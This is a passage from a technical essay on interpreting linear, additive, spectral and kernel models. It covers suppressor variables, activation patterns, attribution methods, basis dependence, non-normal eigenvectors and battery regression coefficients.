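This is a serious limitation, because people usually want explanations about situations that could happen. But the extra difficulty comes from describing which inputs are realistic, which may be simple to do. The lender could deal with the insurance problem by merging the two answers into one input. The theorem is more worrying for images or sound, where recognising a realistic signal may require a network even if the model that classifies it is linear.

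### Additive models

An additive model, which sums one curve per input, has this form:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ)

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that sorting can still work for additive models. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can try every value of each input, find how far that input could move the score, and rank the inputs by that amount. This works for any type of curve, even if each curve is a separate neural network.

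If the inputs are real numbers, the difficulty depends on the type of curve. Splines are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and a computer can calculate their highest and lowest points directly, but finding those points can be intractable for a neural network, even one with a single input. When the curves are neural networks, the fewest-changes problem is NP-complete, as it is for an ordinary network, although finding the smallest sufficient reason remains easier. Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing the range of each input into bins, which many designers of additive models already do.

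They also find that a threshold can make explanation harder. Dividing a prediction among the inputs with SHAP takes polynomial time for a spline model that outputs a number, but the problem becomes #P-complete when a threshold turns that number into a yes or no.

These results extend the advantage of linear models to many nonlinear ones, as long as each curve depends on only one input. Bassan and colleagues leave models with curves that combine several inputs for future work.

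### Worst cases and long answers

Hardness theorems concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly find the fewest input changes that alter the output for every MLP, but there may still be a quick answer for a particular trained network. Approximation can also be hard in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that, for three versions of the smallest sufficient reason in networks with n inputs, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest (√n is 100 for 10,000 inputs).

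Another limitation of the easy results is that an explanation that is quick to compute may be too long for a person to use. For example, if a perceptron has 5,000 inputs, all on and each with weight 1, and a threshold of 2,500, its smallest sufficient reason contains 2,500 inputs, which a computer finds immediately. Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a formal proxy and don't claim that it captures human understanding.

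An explanation with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee can be much shorter. If the other inputs are on or off at random, holding 100 of the 5,000 inputs on keeps the decision about 93% of the time, compared with about 50% if we hold none. This calculation is easy because the weights are equal, but probabilistic guarantees are generally harder to work with than strict ones. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), no polynomial-time method can find the size of the smallest set that keeps a linear model's decision with a given probability, unless every counting problem in #P can also be solved in polynomial time. This does not rule out good approximations. Similarly, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that for decision trees it is easy to find a strict sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped, but NP-hard to find a probabilistic one. For both types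 of model, explanations short enough to read can be hard to compute.

### Linear in what?

The theorems about perceptrons apply to models that are linear in their inputs. Many spectral models calculate features from the inputs and then take a weighted sum of them, a step called a linear readout. Whether the whole model is linear in its inputs depends on how it calculates the features.

The four-sample signals from the beginning show the difference. The coefficient of the slow wave is a = (x₁ − x₃)/2, and that of the fast wave is b = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4. A readout that gives each of them a weight of 4 is the same as a linear model of the samples:

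4a + 4b = 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄

For the signal (5, −2, −1, −2), both sides equal 20. But suppose the readout uses only the sizes of the waves, not their signs, so that the score is 4|a| + 4|b|. Then the signal and its negative, (−5, 2, 1, 2), both score 20. A weighted sum of the samples that gives 20 for the signal must give −20 for its negative, so no set of sample weights can reproduce this model.

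| Model | What the output is linear in | Linear in the raw inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier or wavelet coefficients with a linear readout | Coefficients | Yes |
| Fourier magnitudes with a linear readout | Magnitudes | No |
| Scattering network with a linear classifier | Scattering coefficients | No, because it takes absolute values |
| Kernel method | Features that the kernel defines | Only if the kernel is linear |
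| Koopman model | Observables, the quantities measured from the system | Only if the observables are linear in the state |
| Fourier neural operator | Features in its last layer | No |

The models that are linear in the raw inputs keep the perceptron's advantage, including for real-valued samples that vary independently, since a straight line is a simple spline. The theorems do not prove that the other models are hard to explain, and some may have a different structure that a computer can exploit. But a linear readout alone does not make a model easy to explain, because the last layer of an MLP is also a linear readout. The guard network's output is linear in its six hidden units, and finding the fewest guards is still a vertex cover problem.

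We could instead ask about the features rather than the inputs. We could then use sorting to find which scattering coefficients were enough to settle a decision, but this would work just as well for the last-layer features of a deep network. The scattering model would be easier to explain only if its features were more meaningful than the network's.

Features also usually can't change independently of each other. In the guard network, sorting the hidden units shows that all six must become zero, but it doesn't show that three guards can achieve this. No placement of guards can cover only the corridor between the centre and A, because a guard at either end also watches another corridor. Similarly, if a Koopman model uses both x and x² as observables, an explanation that changes x² from 9 to 16 while leaving x at 3 describes an impossible state.

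## What does a weight in a linear model say about the data?

The complexity results concern what a model does with its inputs, but people also read a model's weights to learn about what produced the data. For example, a neuroscientist might train a linear classifier to tell from brain recordings which hand a person is imagining moving, then look for the largest weights to find the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that the largest weights can point to the wrong regions even when the classifier is the best possible. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed surgery.

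### A signal and a disturbance

Let s be a signal we want to detect and d a disturbance, such as a heartbeat. One sensor picks up both, and a second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second input from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, which is an input that is unrelated to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another input.

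The weight on a suppressor depends on how the disturbance reaches the sensors, so it can change even when the signal does not. If the second sensor recorded 2d instead of d, its best weight would be −½, and if it recorded −d, its best weight would be +1.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in the average value of the first input but not the second, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

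### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, which calculate a signal from the data, from forward models, which describe how the signal appears in the data. A linear model with weight vector w is a backward model. Its output is ŝ = wᵀx, the weighted sum of the inputs. The corresponding forward model is

x = aŝ + ε

where a lists how strongly the output appears in each input, and ε is the part of the data that is uncorrelated with the output. To find a, take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The ε term disappears, leaving Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the inputs, Cov(x, ŝ) is also equal to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

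a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

For a model with one output, dividing by the output's variance only changes the scale, so we can use Σw as the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one input and the model's output.

In the two-sensor example, suppose s and d are independent, with variances S and D. Then

```
Σ  =   S+D   D       w  =    1       Σw  =   S+D-D   =   S
        D    D              -1                D-D        0
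```

The pattern is the signal's variance for the first input and zero for the second, which correctly shows that only the first input contains the signal. In the two-class example, the same conversion gives zero for the second input, even though that input has the larger weight.

The formula also shows that people can read the weights directly if the inputs are uncorrelated. Σ is then diagonal, and each pattern entry is the weight times that input's variance, so the pattern has the same signs and zeros as the weights. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

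Spectral models can have the same problem, because their inputs may be features calculated from the original measurements. Suppose a model detects a worn bearing that adds energy at 100 hertz, in a room where a fan adds a varying amount of energy at 100 hertz and the same amount at 200 hertz. The best weight on the 200-hertz energy is the negative of the weight on the 100-hertz energy, although the bearing makes no sound at 200 hertz. Knowing exactly which wave a coefficient measures doesn't reveal whether its weight detects the bearing or cancels the fan. A linear classifier on scattering coefficients could have similar weights.

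### Penalties and overlapping inputs

A penalty on large weights can fail to remove suppressors. A sparsity penalty adds a multiple of |w₁| + |w₂| to the model's mean squared error, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. In the two-sensor example, let the signal have variance 1 and the disturbance variance 9. As the penalty grows, both weights shrink at almost the same rate. The suppressor's weight reaches zero only when the other weight has fallen to 1/19, and by then the model's error is 92% of what it would be if the model always predicted zero. Ridge regression never removes the suppressor completely.

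Haufe and colleagues tested how penalties affect the weights of logistic regression models, using 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a sparsity penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Converting the weights to activation patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the models had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were stable enough across datasets that they would have been significant in a statistical test.

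The correct answer isn't known for real recordings, but physics provides a partial check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain could explain each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

Patterns are also identifiable in the lender's model, even though the weights are not. Many different pairs of weights for car ownership and car insurance gave every applicant in the training data the same score. The covariance between each input and the score is therefore the same for all these pairs, and so is the activation pattern.

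However, that pattern gives ownership and insurance equal values, so it can't show which of them affects repayment. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem in the brain. If two processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will usually highlight the locations of both. A pattern is also less reliable if some of the disturbance remains in the model's output, because inputs that contain only the disturbance can then appear in the pattern.

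A more basic objection is that the pattern may contain little information about the model. For ordinary least squares, w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the target, so Σw = Cov(x, y). As Haufe and colleagues point out, the pattern then adds nothing to an analysis that compares each input with the target separately. Calculating it does not require training a model. The equality is not exact if the model has a penalty or minimises a different kind of error.

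### How methods for deep networks inherit the problem

Many methods for explaining deep networks give each input an importance score. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues argue in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017) that such methods should work on linear models, the simplest neural networks, and show that several do not. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, which trace a network's output back to its inputs, also reduce to the weights. A common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, reduces to each weight times its input. All four methods give the suppressor a nonzero score.

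*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a wider range of methods on a problem with two inputs, one of them a suppressor. The table applies these methods to the two-sensor model, where the signal has variance 1, the disturbance has variance 9, and both have mean zero.

| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor, x₂ |
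|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | Change in output per unit change in the input | −1 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model that imitates the original near one case | Negative, in proportion to the weight |
| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | The input's contribution to one output | −x₂ |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | Total effect of the input along a path from zero to its actual value | −x₂ |
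| Permutation importance | Increase in mean squared error after shuffling the input | 18, compared with 20 for x₁ |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reverses a decision | Changes x₂ as much as x₁ |
| Activation pattern | Covariance between input and output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output for each value of the input | 0 everywhere |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | 0 |

The methods in the first six rows describe how the model uses its inputs. The last three describe how each input varies with the model's output in the data, so they can show which inputs carry information about the target if the output is accurate. One version of SHAP accounts for correlations between inputs, but Wilming and colleagues found that it still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, which also depends on the value of the other input.

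In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested many of these methods with linear classifiers on 100 simulated datasets. Each dataset contained 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels, with the signal and disturbance in the same corners as in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking pixels with signal above pixels without it, where guessing would give 0.5. When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and permutation importance reached AUCs of only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and activation patterns and FIRM had almost perfect scores. LRP and permutation importance both gave more credit to the corner with only the disturbance than to the corner with only the signal.

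This test scores methods on how well they find pixels related to the target, so methods based on covariance have a natural advantage. It shows that people can't safely treat scores from LIME or permutation importance as evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't show that these methods misdescribe what the classifier uses. Wilming and colleagues also caution that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

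Kindermans and colleagues' PatternNet extends activation patterns to deep networks. It estimates a pattern for each neuron from data, then uses these patterns in place of the weights in a backward pass through the network. In VGG16, an image-recognition network, directions learned from data captured more of the information in neurons' inputs than the weight vectors did. PatternNet was also among the best methods in the linear test by Wilming and colleagues. However, its explanation of an individual image closely matched its average explanation and barely resembled the image, which suggests that the explanation mainly reflected the dataset as a whole.

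### Suppressors in nonlinear models

A nonlinear model can use an input differently from one case to the next, so a single pattern may not be enough. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and uses nearby training data to convert the weights into a pattern.

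Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The target is positive if the signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The best model calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, and classifies by its sign. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the third input usually gets a nonzero score although it contains only the disturbance. PatternLocal instead calculates the covariance between x₃ and the local linear model. This is proportional to

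D × [s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)] = 0

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but PatternLocal gives nearby data more weight. The covariances can differ in a narrow neighbourhood, and as the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the local weights, including the one on the suppressor. The suppressor's score is therefore exactly zero only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to leave the covariances unchanged. In a simulation, Gjølbye and colleagues found that the suppressor's average score was almost zero.

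They also tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 images containing simple shapes and noise. The classifiers were neural networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal clearly did best on a task like the three-input example, where the class depended on the signs of two shapes. When the shapes moved and rotated and the noise was correlated, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes did worse. The filters don't use the classifier at all, so a high score on this benchmark does not by itself show that a method explains the classifier. The researchers also tuned PatternLocal's settings using images with known answers, which most real datasets don't have.

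PatternLocal had mixed results on brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance in the image. When they counted all scores, PatternLocal averaged 0.166, close to LIME's 0.171 but worse than the 0.101 for integrated gradients. When they counted only the highest scores, PatternLocal did best with 0.102, compared with 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned was outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the latter figure varied widely between images.

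### What the model uses and what carries information

The weight of −1 in the two-sensor model correctly describes the model. If the second sensor drifts upwards by one unit, the output falls by one. If someone unplugs the sensor and it reads zero, the output becomes s + d, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 9. A technician who saw only the activation pattern might think the second sensor was unnecessary.

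In an example from Wilming and colleagues, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for the disease differs by sex. A model can therefore diagnose the disease more accurately by adjusting for sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a large weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, may wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable.

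Wilming and colleagues accept that measuring an input's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. But they argue that it gives limited insight into how a model behaves in normal use, because changing one of several correlated inputs creates data unlike the training data. How much this matters depends on the question. A sensor can fail while the others keep working, so its weight describes the effect of a realistic change, but a patient's sex is unlikely to change while their blood marker stays the same.

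Activation patterns can't replace weights for finding out which inputs a model uses. When the lender's model has weights of 3 for car ownership and 0 for insurance, both inputs have the same pattern value, but the model ignores insurance. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of method by keeping only inputs that both influence the model and are related to the target. In the two-sensor example, this would leave only the first input.

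Whether an input carries information about the target can also depend on what else we know. The second sensor's reading alone gives no information about the signal, but combined with the first reading it determines the signal exactly. Wilming and colleagues require an important input to have a statistical relationship with the target by itself. In the three-input example, no input meets this requirement, because the target depends on whether two signals have the same sign and each input contains at most one of them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems like this need a different definition. XAI-TRIS avoids the difficulty by counting the pixels that contain the shapes as important, which is possible only because its designers know where they put the shapes.

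## How much of a coefficient's meaning comes from the chosen basis?

Each weight in a linear model applies to a particular input, and a designer can replace the inputs with others without changing any predictions. With the four-sample signals, weights of 4 on the slow and fast waves gave the same scores as weights of 3, −1, −1 and −1 on the samples. Judging by the wave weights, the model appears to use two waves equally and ignore the other two components, but judging by the sample weights, it appears to use every sample, and the first sample most.

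In general, if the columns of a matrix B are the basis vectors, a signal with coefficients c is x = Bc. A linear model with sample weights w then gives

wᵀx = wᵀBc = (Bᵀw)ᵀc

so its weights on the coefficients are Bᵀw. If the basis is orthonormal, the sum of the squared weights also stays the same, and ridge regression therefore learns the same function from Fourier coefficients as from samples. A sparsity penalty generally doesn't, because it adds up absolute values. For the model above, these total 6 on the samples but only about 4.8 on the waves, once we scale the waves to length one.

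### A spike and a wave

Two descriptions of the same eight-sample signal can be very different. The complex Fourier basis for this length has eight waves, and wave k has the value e^(2πikn/8) at sample n, where n runs from 0 to 7. Each wave completes a whole number of cycles and has magnitude 1 at every sample.

| Signal | Nonzero samples | Nonzero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Single spike, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 8, all equal to 1/8 |
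| Complex wave with 2 cycles | 8, all of size 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with 1 cycle | 6 | 2, both equal to 1/2 |
| Complex wave with 1.5 cycles | 8, all of size 1 | 8, with sizes from 0.13 to 0.64 |

All eight waves equal 1 at the first sample and cancel at every other sample, so an eighth of each adds up to the spike. The last signal is a pure tone, like the second, but its frequency falls between two of the basis frequencies, so describing it takes all eight waves.

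If a signal's coefficients are sparse, meaning most are zero, the signal has a short description for someone who already knows the basis, but the process that produced the signal may not have built it from those components. Any signal has only one nonzero coefficient in a basis that contains the signal itself, so a designer who picks the basis after seeing the data can always get a sparse result. Sparsity is better evidence about the process if the designer chose the basis in advance and the same basis also gives short descriptions of new signals.

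### Bases taken from an operator or from data

Designers can also compute a basis instead of choosing one, using the eigenvectors or singular vectors of an operator, or the principal components of a dataset, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix and point in the directions of greatest variance. These bases are unique only under certain conditions, though they seem less arbitrary than a chosen one. *Spectral Function Space Learning and Numerical Linear Algebra Networks* (Aspri, Frischauf and Scherzer, 2025) shows that data can determine a singular vector up to its sign if its singular value occurs only once. If several singular vectors share a value, the data determine only the space they span, and any rotation within that space gives an equally good set.

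This applies even to the filter that halves the fast wave. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1, ½ and 1, so the fast wave is the only individual direction it determines. The block-shaped signals (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) also pass through unchanged, so they describe this filter just as well as the slow wave, its delayed copy and the constant do. The sinusoids come from also requiring that one basis work for every filter that treats all moments alike.

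Nearly equal values cause a similar problem when there is noise. Suppose two uncorrelated quantities have variances of 1.01 and 1. In a sample of 40,000 observations, a covariance of 0.005 between them could easily arise by chance and would turn the principal components by 22.5 degrees. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same covariance would turn them by only 0.3 degrees. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, find that the error grows with the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger one. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating components with nearly the same variance as a pair rather than interpreting each one separately.

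Even a unique component can combine unrelated quantities. In an example from the PIMS lecture slides *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes*, x and z are independent with variance 1, and y = −x − z. The first principal component is (1, −2, 1), which accounts for 75% of the variance and mixes x with z. In *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) analyse a model of a jet stream whose strength and position vary independently. When the position varies more, relative to its scale, the leading component's coefficient is approximately proportional to the strength multiplied by the displacement, so it measures neither alone.

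### Eigenvectors that are nearly parallel

Eigenvectors can also mislead when they are unique. A matrix A is normal if AA\* = A\*A, where A\* is its conjugate transpose. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that normal matrices have an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. All filters are normal, but many other operators are not. Consider a system with two quantities, where multiplying by this matrix gives the state one step later:

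```
A  =   0.9   1
        0   0.8
```

Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (10, −1), with eigenvalue 0.8. Each shrinks at every step, so the eigenvalues suggest steady decay. But the eigenvectors are less than 6 degrees apart, and describing the state (0, 1) requires large amounts of both:

(0, 1) = 10 × (1, 0) − (10, −1)

The two parts are each about ten times as long as the state and almost cancel. The second part fades faster, so the cancellation weakens and the state grows to 2.7 times its original length after six steps, then decays. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* warns that in such cases the changing pattern of cancellation can matter more than any individual eigenvalue.

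The eigenvalues can also be sensitive to small errors in the matrix. If the zero in the matrix is really 0.03, the larger eigenvalue becomes 1.03 and the state eventually grows without limit. In a normal matrix, an error of this size could raise an eigenvalue of 0.9 to at most 0.93.

This problem matters in practice for fluids. Eigenvalue analysis predicts that the smooth flow between two sliding plates is stable at every speed, but in experiments it can become turbulent. In *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (1993), Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues calculate that small disturbances to flows of this type can grow by a factor of about 100,000 even while every eigenvector decays. The growth has a simple physical mechanism, in which a weak vortex aligned with the flow carries slow fluid into fast regions and fast fluid into slow ones, creating strong streaks. Trefethen and colleagues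 remark that this behaviour appears complicated "only when interpreted in the basis of eigenmodes".

Principal components are always orthogonal, so they can't match the eigenvectors of a non-normal system. Monahan and colleagues show that principal components generally match the eigenvectors of a normal system only if the noise driving it has no spatial pattern. In the tropical Pacific, the leading component of sea surface temperature looks like a mature El Niño, but the disturbances that grow into an El Niño look very different.

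Growth also depends on how we measure size. If we record the second quantity in units a tenth as large, the 1 in the matrix becomes 0.1. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the eigenvectors are now 45 degrees apart and no state ever gets longer. Changing units can also alter singular vectors and principal components, so we need a reason for our choice of units to interpret them. Trefethen and colleagues base their measure of size on the energy of the disturbance.

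### Dividing by small numbers

In an inverse problem, we try to recover an operator's input from its noisy output, as in sharpening a blurred photograph. The operator multiplies the input's kth coefficient by the singular value σₖ, so we recover the coefficient by dividing by σₖ, which also divides the noise. If σₖ = 1/k² and the noise has a typical size of 0.01, the error in the first coefficient is 0.01, but the error in the tenth is 0.01 ÷ (1/10²) = 1.

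A compact operator with infinitely many nonzero singular values always has this problem, because those values must shrink to zero. Kiruluta and colleagues count compactness among the strengths of their models, and it does make an operator easy to approximate with a few terms. But a few terms are enough because the operator nearly erases the rest of the input, which makes the remaining coefficients hard to estimate. When a singular value is exactly zero, as with the filter that destroyed two frequencies, that component lies in the operator's null space, the set of inputs it maps to zero.

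The usual remedy is regularisation, which reduces noise but adds some bias. A ridge penalty of strength λ replaces division by σₖ with multiplication by σₖ/(σₖ² + λ). The table uses λ = 0.0001.

| k | Singular value | Error after plain division | Share of the true coefficient that ridge keeps | Error from noise with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 94% | 0.24 |
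| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 4 | 6% | 0.24 |

The ridge estimate of the twentieth coefficient will usually be small, whatever its true value. Someone who sees a smooth estimated curve can't tell whether the original was smooth or the penalty removed its fine detail.

### Reading a regression curve from batteries

Linear regression is also an inverse problem. Multiplying the data matrix X, which has one row per case, by a weight vector gives the predictions, and training estimates the weights from the targets. If Xv = 0, adding v to the weights doesn't change any prediction on the training data, just as the lender could shift weight between car ownership and insurance.

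In *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues (2023) study this problem in models that predict how many cycles a lithium-ion battery will last before its capacity falls below 80%. The input is a 1,000-point curve showing how the battery's discharge at each voltage changed between its 10th and 100th cycles. There were only 41 training batteries, so the null space has at least 959 dimensions. Engineers often plot the 1,000 weights as a curve and look for peaks that might reveal how batteries wear out.

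Schaeffer and colleagues first tried an artificial problem with a known answer. They generated 50 curves, each a multiple of the same parabola plus some noise, and a target that depended equally on every point, so the true weights formed a flat line. Partial least squares (PLS), which regresses on a few combinations of inputs that vary with the target, found parabola-shaped weights that predicted almost as well as the true ones. Ridge regression also produced a parabola. Both methods exclude the null space, so their weights must be a linear combination of the training curves, and combining these parabolas gives another parabola. The fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring weights, recovered the flat line almost exactly. Both shapes fit the data, and the fused lasso chose the correct one because its penalty favours flat lines.

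The real batteries gave these results. Rescaling means giving the measurements at every voltage the same variance, and the errors are in cycles.

| Method | Error on training set | Error on first test set | Error on second test set | Curve of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 83 | 116 | 217 | Jagged |
| Fused lasso | 68 | 115 | 198 | Three clear regions |
| PLS, rescaled | 57 | 102 | 174 | Frequent changes of sign |
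| Fused lasso, rescaled | 62 | 105 | 192 | Clear, with an extra peak near 3.35 volts |

The most accurate model's coefficient curve is hard to interpret. The fused lasso's curve is much easier to read, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that its negative peak near 2.4 volts may reflect iron atoms in the wrong places in the electrode. They support this with an energy calculation and separate experiments on repairing such defects. When they remove the null-space part of the fused lasso's weights, the training predictions stay identical but the curve becomes less readable, so some of its clarity comes from the penalty rather than the battery data.

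The extra peak near 3.35 volts depends on how the data are scaled. The measurements vary little at that voltage, so a useful weight there would have to be large, and the penalty suppresses it unless the data are rescaled. Rescaling improved the predictions, which is some evidence that the region contains useful information. But in another test, where the true weights were known, rescaling produced spikes at similar voltages that were only noise, and accuracy hardly changed.

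A follow-up, *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients by Comparison with Linearized Compressing Features* (Schaeffer, Droop and colleagues, 2024), used the real battery curves with two artificial targets. With a strong ridge penalty, the weights for both targets were dominated by the directions in which the data varied most, even though one target called for weights of a very different shape. A peak in the weights may therefore show only that the batteries differed a lot at that voltage.

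More data don't always make coefficients easier to interpret. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, predicted how far particles in a simulated glass would move from 276 features of their surroundings. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual distances, but nearly identical features often had large weights of opposite sign. The weights varied little between random training sets, so a lack of data wasn't what made them hard to interpret. Changing the strength of a ridge penalty over several orders of magnitude reordered the weights chaotically but barely changed the accuracy.

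Sharma and colleagues then tried principal components. The first accounted for the most variance but was almost unrelated to how far the particles moved. The second had a correlation of magnitude 0.93 with local particle density, which gave it a clear physical meaning. The third through fifth had no clear interpretation.

### Kernel methods

The parabola appeared because the weights had to be a sum of training examples. The same fact underlies kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features. The kernel's similarity score K(x, x′) is the inner product of the two inputs' features, ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. The model is linear in those features, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, and training minimises the errors on n examples plus a penalty λ‖w‖².

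Kiruluta and colleagues give the standard derivation of the solution. They split w into a weighted sum of the training features φ(xᵢ) and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part has an inner product of zero with every φ(xᵢ), so it increases the penalty without affecting any training prediction, and the best solution leaves it out. Therefore w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), which gives the usual kernel formula, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

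This result, the representer theorem, replaces a search over infinitely many weights with a search for n numbers, each attached to a training example. If the errors are squared, the solution is α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K now stands for the table of similarities between training examples and y for their targets. Multiplying both sides by K + λI and rearranging gives

αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / λ

Each coefficient is therefore the model's remaining error on that example, divided by the penalty strength. A large coefficient marks an example the model still fits badly, not a typical one. Such an example may be an unusual case or a recording mistake.

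For a single prediction, the terms αᵢK(x, xᵢ) add up exactly to the output. *TREX* (2020), which adapts this idea to explain ensembles of decision trees, treats terms of this kind as the contributions of the training examples. An example's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose two patients in a training set are identical, each with a target of 1, a similarity of 1 to themselves and each other, and no similarity to the other training patients. With λ = 0.1, the model predicts 0.95 for a third identical patient, and each of the two contributes 0.48. If we delete one and retrain, the prediction falls only to 0.91, because the remaining patient's coefficient nearly doubles.

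The weights on the features are no easier to use. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) notes that a kernel model can make predictions without calculating its features. This saves computation, but there may then be no list of weights to read. For images with 1,000 pixels, the kernel (x·x′)⁵ has more than eight trillion features, each a distinct product of pixel values, and some common kernels have infinitely many.

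The features aren't unique either. For inputs with two numbers, the kernel (x·x′)² equals the inner product of the features

(x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

but also that of

(x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂, x₁² + x₂²) / √2

Models with these two sets of features make the same predictions, but only one has a weight that applies to x₁² alone. Being linear in a Hilbert space makes a model easier to train and analyze, but it doesn't make the model's terms meaningful to a person.

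The expansion over examples can still be useful if only a few terms matter and the kernel's measure of similarity matches the reader's judgment. For example, a doctor could learn that a prediction depends mostly on three earlier patients and look up their records. However, *Kernel methods in machine learning* warns that the expansion can have too many terms in practice. Deep networks can be explained this way too. *TREX* describes earlier work that freezes all but a network's last layer, treats the frozen layers as φ, and expands the last layer over the training examples.

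### When a basis has a meaning of its own

A basis is more than a convenient notation if independent evidence shows that its elements correspond to something. A physical law can provide that evidence. Trefethen and colleagues note that musical instruments and vibrating structures have normal or nearly normal operators, so their eigenvalues give their resonant frequencies. A coefficient then describes a vibration that can continue largely independently of the others. A physical law is not enough without this independence, because the eigenvectors of the sliding-plate flow also come from physics but describe its growth poorly.

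Symmetry justifies the Fourier basis only when a system follows the same rules at every moment. In the battery curves, a peak at 3.3 volts is evidence of a different chemical process than a peak at 2.4 volts, so there is no particular reason to describe those curves with sinusoids.

If the measuring process is known, its singular vectors show what the instrument can detect. Aspri and colleagues test their method on the Radon transform, an operator that describes how a CT scanner turns a slice of the body into X-ray measurements. Its singular values are known exactly, so an engineer can calculate how much noise will affect each coefficient. The singular vectors describe the scanner's sensitivity and needn't correspond to organs or tumours. When Aspri and colleagues learned components from training examples instead, they couldn't recover some of the low-frequency ones.

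Interventions can test an interpretation whatever the source of the basis. If the weights near 2.4 volts reflect misplaced iron atoms, repairing those defects should change that part of the curve and extend the battery's life. Monahan and colleagues report that disturbances shaped like the leading component of Pacific temperatures don't produce strong El Niño events, so by a similar test, that component doesn't describe what triggers El Niño. Interventions are especially important for functions learned from data, including dictionaries learned from deep networks, because these often aren't derived from a physical law, a symmetry or a known instrument.

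## What do the coefficients of a scattering network mean?

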